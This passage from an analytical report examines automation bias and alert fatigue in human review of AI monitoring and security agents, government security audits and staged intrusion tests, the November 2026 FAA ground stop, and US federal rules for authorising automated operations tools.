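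The advice also helped. When the agent correctly cleared an email, analysts made far fewer false accusations than they did alone. Accepting a verdict that is right 95% of the time isn't obviously a mistake either, particularly for analysts who wrongly accused a third of harmless emails without it. The 25 emails took about 51 minutes with AI and 57 without, a difference that could easily be chance. (Bono's table labels these times as seconds, but the figures only add up as minutes.)

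Experiments in other fields found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted assessments of tissue samples. They changed their minds to follow the AI 67 times, correcting a wrong answer in 29 cases and abandoning a right one in 38. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more common, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate. These counts partly depend on how often the AI was wrong, so an assistant with a different error rate could produce a net benefit.

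People can also trust a tool too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from West Point, the US military academy, with one from the general public on an identification task. Participants switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The experiment covered only errors of commission, so it provides little evidence about what people overlook when a tool raises no alert.

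### Alert fatigue and rare faults

Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts after they have dealt with many that needed no action. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centers. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate.

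Most of those alerts were what another interviewee called "benign triggers", in which the rule works as written but the activity is legitimate. One SOC had a rule that looked for the words "drop table", a database command that attackers use to delete data. A customer that sold furniture triggered it whenever somebody bought a drop table. A more accurate statistical model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the tool lacks information about the business. In another case, a security team investigated a surge in network traffic from a newly installed tool. The network team sat next to the security team, but nobody had mentioned the installation.

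Incentives can make the problem worse. Interviewees said analysts who monitor other companies' networks report too much to their customers because they fear missing something. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many alerts they close, which rewards fast decisions. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through their managers, so the study shows what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are.

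In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found their malware, and a security operations center (SOC) in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. Target's security staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malware automatically. Many SOCs do this because they expect false alarms and don't want a tool to disrupt the business. Distrust of the tool may explain why the Minneapolis team did nothing, but the public account doesn't establish that.

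Rarity itself makes people less likely to notice a problem. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Participants were significantly more likely to fall for an attack when attacks were rarest. The researchers call this a "prevalence paradox", in which people become worse at spotting the remaining attacks as automation removes more of them.

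Better automation can reduce the total number of errors even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If an agent proposes 100 repairs, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones, eight bad repairs get through. If the agent improves until only one repair in 100 is wrong, and the reviewer then catches just 30% of the errors, an average of 0.7 bad repairs per 100 get through. But it is dangerous for a company to give the improved agent more authority on the assumption that the reviewer still catches 60% of its errors.

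### The staffing sum

Even an alert reviewer with perfect judgement needs time. The company in the earlier example, which checks 10,000 metrics every minute, gets 1,440 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, they take

1,440 × 10 ÷ 60 = 240 hours

which is 30 eight-hour shifts every day. If each employee works 220 shifts a year, the company needs about 50 people. They would find 4.5 real faults a day, at a cost of roughly 53 working hours per fault.

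Ten minutes per alert is an assumption, and simple alerts take less time. In *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025), 13 people without security experience classified network alerts. They averaged 187 seconds per alert when working alone and 142 seconds with an assistant that selected relevant evidence.

| Time per alert | Hours a day | Eight-hour shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
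| 10 minutes | 240 | 30 |
| 187 seconds | 75 | 9.4 |
| 142 seconds | 57 | 7.1 |
| 1 minute | 24 | 3 |

Diagnosing a slow payment service usually takes longer than labeling a network alert, so the first row may be closer to operations work. If engineers rotated shifts so that one was always on duty, and took no breaks, they could spend ten minutes on each of 144 alerts a day. To stay within that limit, the company would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 in 10,000 checks to 1 in 100,000, or combine ten alerts into each notification.

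In practice, people skim alerts. At the Huawei researchers' limit of 200 alerts an hour, a team of five would have 90 seconds for each one. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 115 million network alerts collected from one SOC over four years, or almost 79,000 a day. Giving each of those ten minutes would take more than 1,600 shifts a day. At that volume, "a human reviews every alert" can't be literally true, and a useful description of the process would state which alerts people open and for how long.

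### Studies with on-call engineers

Studies of engineers at work mostly measure speed. In *Nissist*, An, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a Microsoft tool that turns written troubleshooting guides into repair steps. Twenty new and experienced on-call engineers handled five incidents, some by hand and some with the tool. The tool cut mitigation time by 98.93% for simple incidents and 94.85% for hard ones. It completed 77% of the simple cases and 53% of the hard ones without human intervention.

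At those rates, a simple incident that took 30 minutes by hand would take about 20 seconds. That is impressive if the steps are right, but it leaves almost no time to check them. An and colleagues didn't test how engineers responded to wrong steps, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed one.

D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, followed eight on-call engineers at AWS through 232 incidents in 17 weeks. An agent posted a first assessment of each incident, typically within 36 seconds, and the engineers made the decisions. The engineers liked the agent and wanted to keep it. But the weekly average time to resolve an automated alert ranged from less than a day to almost 13 days, and the study had no comparison group. The researchers didn't report how often the agent was wrong or how often the engineers corrected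 it.

In *ARGUS* (2026), six engineers from one on-call team assessed a diagnostic agent their own organisation had developed. The study reports that the engineers verify each suggested command before running it. However, the researchers warn that the engineers may have given favourable answers about a colleague's tool, and people can overestimate how carefully they check.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 SOC employees real alerts from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alerts correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. They may have relied on experience they couldn't put into words, or some may have guessed correctly. Either way, a log that records only "approved" or "dismissed" doesn't show whether anybody examined the evidence.

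### Remedies

#### Grouping alerts and showing evidence

Alert grouping has the most predictable benefit, because it reduces the number of decisions. If the company combined its 1,440 alerts into 144 notifications, review would take three shifts a day instead of 30. Real faults would also make up a larger share of what engineers see, which should help with the prevalence problem. Bono found a similar benefit from filtering. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, and 83% of that gain came from not having to read emails the agent had cleared, with the rest coming from its verdicts and explanations.

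According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. For example, a graph in which memory starts to rise two minutes after the payment release lets the engineer check the claim that the release is to blame, whereas a confident paragraph making the same claim may persuade the engineer without helping them check it.

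The assistant that Singh and colleagues tested presents evidence for and against each type of attack but makes no recommendation. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5% when the assistant offered all the relevant evidence at once, but didn't improve when the person and the assistant took turns choosing what to look at. The result is encouraging but preliminary, because the study had only 13 participants, none of them security analysts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a similar approach in a working SOC, where an AI companion gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, and the analyst decides. The researchers introduced it only to experienced analysts, who chose whether to use it, so its effect on beginners is unknown.

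Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent's record separate observed facts, each with its source and time, from inferences, each with a stated uncertainty. This should make the record easier to check, but stating uncertainty does not guarantee better decisions. In Bono's study, analysts knew the agent's approximate accuracy, and 46% still accepted a wrong all-clear. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how different displays of confidence affect security analysts' decisions.

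A tool can also withhold advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found less harm from wrong advice overall but more missed cases. This suggests that a monitoring tool needs to show "no advice" differently from "no problem", or engineers may treat them as the same.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. But it takes extra time, and Singh and colleagues warn that it may lead experienced analysts to underuse good advice. The method is better suited to a few severe incidents a week than to 1,440 alerts a day.

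#### Checking silent periods

None of these measures helps with a fault that triggers no alert. In the AI inference data that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, monitors were not the first to detect about a quarter of severe incidents, which is a good reason to examine some periods without alerts. Random sampling finds few faults, however. In the earlier example of 1,000 five-minute periods, 970 had no alert, and five of those contained a fault. An engineer who checked 50 of the 970 at random would have only a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five.

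Choosing the sample deliberately should work better. A team could check quiet periods just after a release, periods when customers complained, and periods when the detector's score came close to the threshold. It would still need some random checks, because the chosen periods reflect the faults the team already expects. The studies above don't test how well on-call teams perform such reviews.

#### Practice drills

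Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, if that was impractical, giving them a simulator. An operations team could have engineers diagnose some minor incidents before opening the agent's report, or practice on faults injected into a test system. Drills can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. She also pointed out that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

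Her argument is plausible, but these studies don't measure whether drills shorten real outages. Who is on call may matter as much. The AWS engineers in D'Antonio and Xie's study also developed the service, which gave them another way to keep their knowledge current that a separate operations team would lack if it only approved an agent's proposals.

#### Approval before risky actions

Approval works only if reviewers can reject a proposal about as easily as they can accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen that requires one click to accept and a long form to reject would create the same imbalance.

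An engineer with an hour a day for approvals can spend 20 minutes on each of three requests, but only one minute on each of 60. It therefore makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database, and to let software make small, reversible repairs within fixed limits. Dangerous deletions are seldom urgent, so they can usually wait for approval. But Bainbridge accepted that when a system can fail within seconds, only a reliable automatic response is fast enough.

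### The case against review

Reviewers can make results worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help because they made all the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Review also delays every correct repair, so outages last longer.

*SIR-Bench* (2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt that a human should confirm everything. A security agent recognised 461 of 475 real incidents (97.1%) and rejected 234 of 319 false alarms (73.4%). The paper estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure recognise 85–90% of real incidents and reject 70–80% of false alarms. The analysts' figures come from general operational data, so the agent and the analysts didn't judge the same cases.

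Suppose an analyst who recognises 90% of real incidents and rejects 75% of false alarms has to confirm each of the agent's findings. If the analyst's errors were independent of the agent's, the analyst would remove about 64 of the 85 false alarms but also dismiss 46 real incidents, and detection would fall from 97% to 87%. This would do more harm than good if a missed incident is much worse than a false alarm. The company could instead accept all the agent's findings and have the analyst look for incidents the agent missed.

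Bono argues against that use of time as well. Because analysts tend to agree with the agent's all-clears, he sees little benefit in showing them emails it has cleared, and Microsoft's product closes such emails automatically. His own figures suggest that the benefit can be substantial when the agent is imperfect. If it finds 80% of attacks, the share that analysts catch is

flagged emails only: 0.8 × 88% ≈ 70%

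all emails: 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 54% ≈ 81%

Reviewing the cleared emails would therefore catch another 11% of all attacks, even though nearly half of the analysts accepted the wrong verdict. If the agent finds every attack, as it did on Bono's original emails, the extra review catches nothing. To decide whether to add this review, a company needs to know the agent's recall on its own data, and measuring that requires people to examine at least a sample of the emails the agent cleared.

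### From the laboratory to on-call work

Many experiments on automation bias use participants with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did their own kind of work.

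Bono's result is an exception, because his participants were professionals doing a familiar task, and he paid them more for accurate answers. But they were new to the agent and worked from files and screenshots instead of their usual tools. Two of every 25 emails contained planted errors. Errors from a good tool in daily use might be much rarer, and Sawyer and Hancock's experiment suggests that reviewers would then catch a smaller share of them.

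Unlike people in experiments, on-call engineers can run another query, ask a colleague and see whether a repair worked. If an engineer approves a restart and the payment service is slow again ten minutes later, the mistake is obvious. An engineer who wrongly dismisses an alert or relies on a dashboard that shows no problem gets no such feedback until customers complain. Laboratory findings about overlooked problems therefore probably apply to operations better than findings about wrong repairs, although fatigue and pressure during a real outage could make both kinds of error worse.

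A team could test this on its own incidents. For a random half of minor incidents, it could hide the agent's diagnosis until the engineer has written their own, then compare engineers' accuracy and speed across the two halves. To find out whether engineers notice wrong advice, it could plant false diagnoses in drills, where following one wouldn't harm customers.

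## Audits, intrusion tests and failures in government networks

Some US government auditors already run drills of this kind on live networks, staging a harmless attack without warning the defenders to see whether they notice. In three such tests in 2022 and 2023, the defenders noticed almost nothing. The tests mainly exposed weaknesses in conventional security monitoring. Evidence on how well AIOps works in government is thinner and comes mostly from the agencies and vendors.

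### Government uses of AIOps

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages federal buildings and buys technology for other agencies. GSA's *AIOps*, a web page from about 2022, describes a commercial product, Dynatrace, that monitors five applications for GSA's buildings service. It gives each application an Apdex score, an open standard for how responsive software is to its users. The team sets a target response time. Requests that meet it count as satisfied, and those that take up to four times as long count as tolerable. Then

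Apdex = (satisfied + tolerable ÷ 2) ÷ all requests

A perfect score is 1. If a regional office that sends 1% of the requests loses access completely while everyone else gets fast answers, the score falls only to 0.99. Optus's national call volumes hid its failed emergency calls in the same way.

GSA's operations staff also use Dynatrace to reconstruct the events before an outage, work they previously left to developers, but people still decide what to do. GSA reports that the product helps developers find and fix slow parts of an application, but gives no figures for outages before and after it was introduced. GSA also acknowledges that the volume of information makes it hard to identify problems quickly, yet predicts elsewhere on the page that AIOps tools will respond faster as the amount of data grows.

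Much of the page's product information repeats vendors' claims. One vendor advertises more than 500 ready-made connections to other software, which doesn't show how accurate its alerts are. Dynatrace promotes a feature that withholds alerts and repairs when an anomaly affects few or no customers. This could spare engineers many useless alerts, but it might also have suppressed the important alert at Optus.

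The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies protect their networks, has planned to use AI in its main monitoring programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) that CISA intended to pilot an AI tool with one agency in early 2025. CISA also planned to try using anomaly detection to find errors in the monitoring data itself, and GAO's audit suggests there were many.

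### The federal monitoring programme

CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme began in 2012, and GAO has put its cost through 2031 at around $10 billion. Automated tools on an agency's network report which devices are connected and what software they run. A collection point compares this information with what the agency expects, such as approved security settings. Checking a device against a list of approved settings follows a fixed rule and needs no machine learning. The results go to the agency's dashboard, which CISA can query from a government-wide dashboard.

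GAO surveyed 23 large civilian agencies and compared the programme's documents with its stated goals.

| Officials' answer | Agencies, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| CDM helped reduce exposure to attack | 22 |
| CDM improved incident response at least somewhat | 14 |
| Network-security and data-protection functions were not fully in place | 21 |
| They had problems integrating data or with its quality | 20 |
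| They had problems with hardware inventories, such as duplicate devices | 16 |
| They corrected data by hand for a required security report | 7 |

Three of the seven agencies that corrected data by hand had to do so every time. GAO concluded that CDM was meeting its goals for reducing exposure and improving incident response, but only partly meeting its goals for visibility and automated reporting. The conclusions about exposure and incident response rest partly on officials' opinions. Officials cannot describe the attacks a tool missed, so their favourable survey answers are much weaker evidence than a test.

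Duplicate records can hide gaps in monitoring. In an earlier audit of three agencies, published in 2020, GAO found that one agency's tools gave about 40% of its hardware at least two identifiers. Imagine an agency with 1,000 devices, of which only 700 report to the dashboard. If 40% of those 700 appear twice, the dashboard contains

700 × 1.4 = 980 records

The agency appears to be monitoring 98% of its devices, above the government's 90% target, even though 300 send no data. Duplicate records would also make it harder for a detector to learn what is normal for each device, because they would split one machine's history between two records.

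GAO recommended that CISA set milestones for fixing data quality. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, accepted the recommendation but said data quality is a daily responsibility rather than a project with milestones. That description is reasonable, since agencies add and retire devices all the time, but the problems had lasted since at least 2020, and without milestones outsiders can't easily tell whether they are shrinking. The department also promised a roadmap for the missing network-security and data-protection functions by the end of 2026.

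Individual departments have similar trouble. *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management* (2024), by the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, concludes that data quality problems and ineffective management hindered the department's continuous-monitoring programme.

### Tests with staged attacks

Inspectors general, who are independent auditors within government departments, used fake personal records at the Commerce and Interior departments to test whether defenders would notice a theft. No real person's data was at risk, and the testers knew exactly what the defenders should have found. CISA ran a longer exercise against an unnamed civilian agency.

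| Tested organisation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, Office of the Secretary | More than 70 activities over six days in March 2022 | The office's security centre missed over 98% |
| Interior, cloud storage | More than 100 attempts to remove fake sensitive data | The department blocked and detected none |
| Unnamed civilian agency | Eight-month exercise that began in early 2023 | The agency failed to identify malicious activity |

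#### Commerce

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Fundamental Deficiencies in OS’ Cybersecurity Incident Response Program* (2023) describes a security tool that worked but had the wrong settings. A contractor had left part of the laptop protection software in observation mode, in which it recorded suspicious activity but blocked almost none of it, stopping only one of about 70 test activities. If a team forgets to end a trial in shadow mode, people may assume the tool is protecting them because they can see that it is installed.

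The software may have detected more of the attacks than the staff did, since it was still logging them. But the office had no system for automatically collecting security records in one place. A separate, department-wide security centre found one of the tests by chance while updating its own tools, and told the office two days after the testing ended.

The office's security centre did not respond to the removal of more than 100,000 fictitious personal records. Poor communication between the two centres, which couldn't see each other's incident tickets, slowed the response. The software's administrator password was still the vendor's default, and the office took 24 days to change it after the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General raised the problem.

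Officials blamed conflicting security rules, repeated reorganisations and high staff turnover, which are plausible explanations. The department accepted all 14 recommendations. The 98% figure doesn't estimate how often the office would miss attacks in general, because the 70 activities weren't independent trials. One wrong setting could explain many of the failures.

#### Interior

The Interior test concerned a tool meant to stop sensitive data from leaving the department's cloud systems. *The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data* (2024), from the department's Office of Inspector General, evaluates whether personal information stored there was at risk. SC Magazine's *Department of Interior OIG successfully hacks agency cloud in test* reports that the testers removed more than a gigabyte of fake data while watching the department's logs and incident records in real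 time, which let them check whether anyone had noticed instead of relying on what staff remembered afterwards.

If the attempts were independent, 100 misses in a row would make a detection rate above 3% very unlikely. As at Commerce, they probably weren't independent, but that matters less here because missing every attempt is just as serious whether one fault or many caused it.

According to the inspector general's findings in E&E News' *White-hat hackers pierced Interior's cloud, swiped 'personal' data*, the hackers used well-known methods. The department had also never run the required regular tests of these controls. A much smaller internal test could therefore have revealed the problem, and five attempts with fake data would have been enough.

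#### The unnamed agency

CISA's exercise in early 2023 was closer to a real intrusion by a foreign state. The team began without notice and measured how long an intruder might remain in the network, then worked with the target agency's staff. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency*, the target agency failed to identify malicious activity, collected logs poorly and had too few barriers between parts of its network.

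The agency also relied on "known-bad" detection, which looks for traces that match earlier attacks and can miss an intruder who leaves different ones. This gap is the best argument in these tests for anomaly detection, because a detector that learns what is normal doesn't need examples of earlier attacks, though it does need logs. If an intruder is already in the network when the team collects training data, the detector may learn the intruder's behaviour as normal, just as it would with a slow memory leak.

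These three tests show that an agency can have the usual security tools and still miss common attacks. They can't give a failure rate for the whole government. They cover only three organisations, which the auditors may have chosen because they suspected problems, and which have since had several years to make repairs.

#### A detection that worked

In June 2023, the State Department detected intruders reading email in Exchange Online. Its security staff had written their own alert rule, which used a log of access to individual mailbox items. At the time, Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the staff investigated anyway and alerted Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, published its review of the intrusion in 2024.

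The rule was fairly simple. It worked because the department had paid for the right log, its staff knew what unusual access looked like, and they still took the alert seriously after earlier false alarms. They might not have done so if the rule had produced hundreds of false alarms a day. The case is also known because the rule succeeded, and nobody can count the intrusions that similar rules missed.

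### The FAA ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted most flights across the United States for more than four hours after radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 2001. *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* (Silverman, 2026) reports the FAA's count of about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the agency cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause them all.

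The trouble began while L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was upgrading a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. It was replacing an old copper connection with fibre and installing a new router. The network then filled with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overwhelmed older equipment. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. L3Harris had installed a similar router in Texas a few weeks earlier.

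By early December, the people and companies involved still disagreed about the cause.

| Source | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA | A technician forced the installation through, unaware that the fibre line had a fault |
| Sean Duffy, transportation secretary | L3Harris configured the router wrongly, which created a loop of data |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible |
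| The router's maker | The device worked as the installer had configured it |

These explanations can all be partly true. A faulty line could have exposed an incompatibility that a different configuration would have avoided. Each side also has something at stake. The contractor and manufacturer could lose business, and Duffy nearly doubled his FAA funding request to $50 billion after the outage.

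Bedford told Congress that technicians had already tried and failed to install the device on 21 October, according to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). A failed change is useful evidence even if it does no damage. A rule that blocked a second attempt until someone had explained why the first one failed might have prevented the outage.

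The FAA allowed the work during the day because it considered upgrades at remote sites low-risk. *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (Funk, 2026) reports 68 previous projects with these routers, which seemed to support this view. But even if one installation in 25 caused a flood, the chance of 68 in a row without one would still be about 6%. The earlier record was therefore reassuring about common faults but not about rare ones. It was least informative about sites with a faulty fibre line, just as the slow rollout of Microsoft's July update showed little about how it would behave under heavy load.

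#### Monitoring during the outage

Criticism of the FAA's monitoring mostly concerns how long L3Harris took to find the source, which in AIOps terms is a problem of localisation rather than detection. Air traffic controllers soon reported intermittent radar and radio signals, but these appeared at centres across the country, far from the router that had caused them.

Five days after the outage, Duffy argued that L3Harris could have shortened it by locating and isolating the router faster. On 2 December, he told senators that there had been "inadequate monitoring of the network", as ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports. He added that the technicians in Arkansas were not adequately equipped to monitor for problems, according to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). He also acknowledged that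 the FAA should have supervised its contractor better.

Duffy's department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and promised to invest in better monitoring, but disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over network test logs. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, notes that the company did not say in its 30 November statement how long tracing the flood took. Until investigators publish a timeline, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from missing data, poor tools or slow decisions.

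None of these accounts attributes the outage to AIOps or any other AI tool. A better monitoring tool, even a simple one, might have helped. A fixed threshold could have flagged a router making more than 200 connection attempts a second, provided that someone was collecting that metric for each site. A list of recent changes would have pointed to El Dorado, where work was under way, but less clearly to Amarillo. The monitoring would also have needed a route that the flood couldn't block, since the disruption affected both primary and backup lines.

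The outage closely resembled one in 2009, which delayed 820 flights. The department's inspector general traced the 2009 outage to a router that a technician from Harris, L3Harris's predecessor, had misconfigured. A former senior official in the inspector general's office told Funk that the FAA had a long history of weak contractor oversight. GAO's 2020 audit of CDM included the FAA but examined hardware inventories and security settings, and an agency can correct every problem found in such an audit and still be unable to find a malfunctioning router quickly.

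### Auditing machine-learning tools

Most of the weaknesses in these cases lay outside the detector, so they would also affect a machine-learning tool on the same network. A more accurate model can't score logs that an agency doesn't collect. It also can't stop an attack if a contractor has left it in observation mode, or if two security centres can't see each other's tickets. An agency that buys an AIOps tool before fixing such problems may spend more money and still fail in the same way.

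The audits are much weaker evidence on whether a machine-learning detector would be better or worse than the tools it replaced, because staged attacks measure recall but not precision. A detector that flagged every file leaving Interior's cloud would have caught all of the inspector general's attempts, but it would have been useless in practice because it would also have flagged every legitimate transfer.

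Suppose a new detector catches 60 of 70 staged attacks in six days, a recall of 86%, but also raises 1,440 false alarms a day, as in the earlier example. Its precision would be about 0.7%, but it would look excellent if an auditor reported only the recall. A fair test therefore has to count false alarms over the same period and check how many alerts staff opened.

The results of such a test may also go out of date sooner. A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same data until someone edits it, whereas a learned model can change each time the agency retrains it. Auditors could leave the agency with a small set of staged attacks to repeat after every retraining. The attacks would need to vary, because a team could otherwise tune the detector to catch them. The agency would also have to keep the staged attacks out of its training examples of normal activity, or each test would make the next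 attack harder to detect.

A tool that can make repairs needs a further test. An auditor could stage something unusual but harmless, such as a large planned backup, and see whether the tool cuts off a healthy server. In a government network, cutting off a healthy server could interrupt benefit payments or air traffic data even without an attacker. It is safest to run the test on a copy of the system first.

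Auditors can make their findings more useful by recording separately whether the data reached the tool, whether the tool raised an alert, whether a person opened it, and whether that person acted. At the Department of Commerce, the protection software recorded suspicious activity that the security centre failed to notice. The department can't tell from a single figure of 98% missed how much of the problem a better detector would solve and how much staff could solve by reading the logs they already had.

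## Rules and assurance practices for government networks

Auditors usually test a monitoring tool after an agency has begun to rely on it. In the United States, two sets of rules govern the earlier decision about whether to rely on it, one for the security of government computer systems and one for AI. Neither sets a minimum accuracy for monitoring tools. A named official weighs the evidence and accepts the remaining risk, so the decision depends heavily on what evidence the agency asks for.

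Suppose an agency runs a website where people apply for benefits. The site uses 40 servers in a commercial cloud. Its software slowly leaks memory, so engineers restart a sluggish server about 60 times a month. The agency wants an AIOps tool to find these servers and restart them without human approval, which is L4 on the authority scale. In about 2022, GSA was planning something similar for employees' laptops and desktops, where it would predict failures and start some repairs automatically.

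Even a restart interrupts whatever the server was doing, and nobody can undo it. A rollback test for this tool therefore has to check that other servers take over the traffic, that the restarted server comes back healthy, and that engineers can quickly remove the tool's permission and continue the work by hand.

### Authorisation to operate

Before a federal agency runs a computer system, a senior official must accept the security risk on the agency's behalf by signing an authorisation to operate (ATO). The process comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical standards. The agency rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause as low, moderate or high. It then selects safeguards, called controls, from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, puts them in place and has an assessor test them. The official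 uses the results to decide whether to sign.

The benefits site already has an ATO, but the official signed it assuming that a person would decide on each restart. Giving that decision to a tool changes the risk, so the agency has to analyse the change and the official has to accept it. Five of the catalogue's controls matter most for this change.

| Control | What it requires | For the restart tool |
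|---|---|---|
| System monitoring (SI-4) | Watch for attacks and unauthorised connections | Watch the tool's own account for misuse |
| Log review (AU-6) | Review logs at set intervals for unusual activity | Have an engineer read the restart log every week |
| Continuous monitoring (CA-7) | Choose security measures, check them at set intervals and respond | Track whether the tool stays within its limits |
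| Least privilege (AC-6) | Grant only the access a task needs | Allow restarts of these 40 servers and nothing else |
| Impact analysis (CM-4) | Analyse a change before making it | Try the tool on a copy of the site |

SI-4 is mainly about attacks, so a monitor that detects every intrusion but no memory leaks could satisfy it. The catalogue also lets each agency decide details such as how often to review logs, so two agencies can apply the same control with very different rigour.

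NIST's SP 800-137, a 2011 guide, describes "continuous monitoring" in government security as keeping officials aware of security, weaknesses and threats so that they can make decisions about risk. The agency sets a strategy, chooses what to measure and how often, collects and analyses the data, responds, and revises the strategy. "Continuous" means often enough to support those decisions, which for some controls might be once a quarter. An AIOps tool that reads memory use every few seconds is not doing continuous monitoring in this sense, and the agency also has to monitor the tool's own safeguards.

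A poor measure would make this monitoring worthless. If the agency counted a restart as successful whenever memory use fell afterwards, the tool would score close to 100% even if it chose servers at random, because restarting a server clears its memory. A better measure would compare applicants' response times on the restarted servers with those on similar servers that the tool left alone.

#### Logs

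The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, set logging rules in a 2021 memo, M-21-31. The memo defined four levels of maturity, from EL0 to EL3, and gave agencies two years to reach EL3. It required them to keep most logs in searchable storage for 12 months and in cheaper storage for another 18. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2023 that most large agencies had missed the deadline.

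OMB wrote the memo to help investigate intrusions, so it doesn't require all the information an engineer would need to judge a restart. The agency should also record the readings that triggered the restart, the anomaly score, the model version, the exact command and the result. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an agent's record include its hypotheses as well as its tool calls. In the restart case, that would show whether the tool's hypotheses had included an overloaded database before it identified the server as the cause.

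Some of these logs are probably also federal records. According to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, this depends partly on whether an agency relies on the material to make decisions or incorporates it into a system. A score that triggered a restart would seem to qualify. The agency could then delete it only under a schedule the National Archives had approved, though the guidance allows early disposal of many short-lived records.

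### FedRAMP and cloud services

The agency doesn't run the cloud that hosts its servers, and the AIOps tool may also be a cloud service. FedRAMP, a federal programme, assesses the security of commercial cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to assess them from scratch.

FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that each agency must still issue its own ATO for a product that FedRAMP has approved. The programme now calls its approval a "certification". Many people inside and outside government had wrongly believed that a "FedRAMP authorization" accepted the risk for every agency. A certified AIOps tool has passed a security assessment, but that assessment doesn't show whether the tool restarts the right server.

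FedRAMP has also renamed most of its continuous monitoring "ongoing certification", because the old term had come to mean little more than scanning for vulnerabilities. Providers must send agencies a report every three months, according to Secureframe, a compliance software company. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires agencies to review each report and assess how changes to the service affect the risk they accepted in their authorization to operate. For services already certified, these rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027 on the newer certification path and on 2 April on the older one, with grace periods for both.

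A quarterly report is too slow for some changes to an AI tool. A vendor could replace the language model behind the restart tool in January, and the agency might not read about it until April. The agency could require advance notice of model changes in its contract and return the tool to shadow mode until agency staff had tested the new model.

Reports after an incident arrive much faster. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) lists update intervals ranging from every three hours to every business day. The deadline for the final report ranges from three hours to three business days after recovery. Providers must add the root cause when they know it, which would help the agency determine whether a wave of restarts began with its own servers or with the underlying cloud.

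### Whether the tool is high-impact AI

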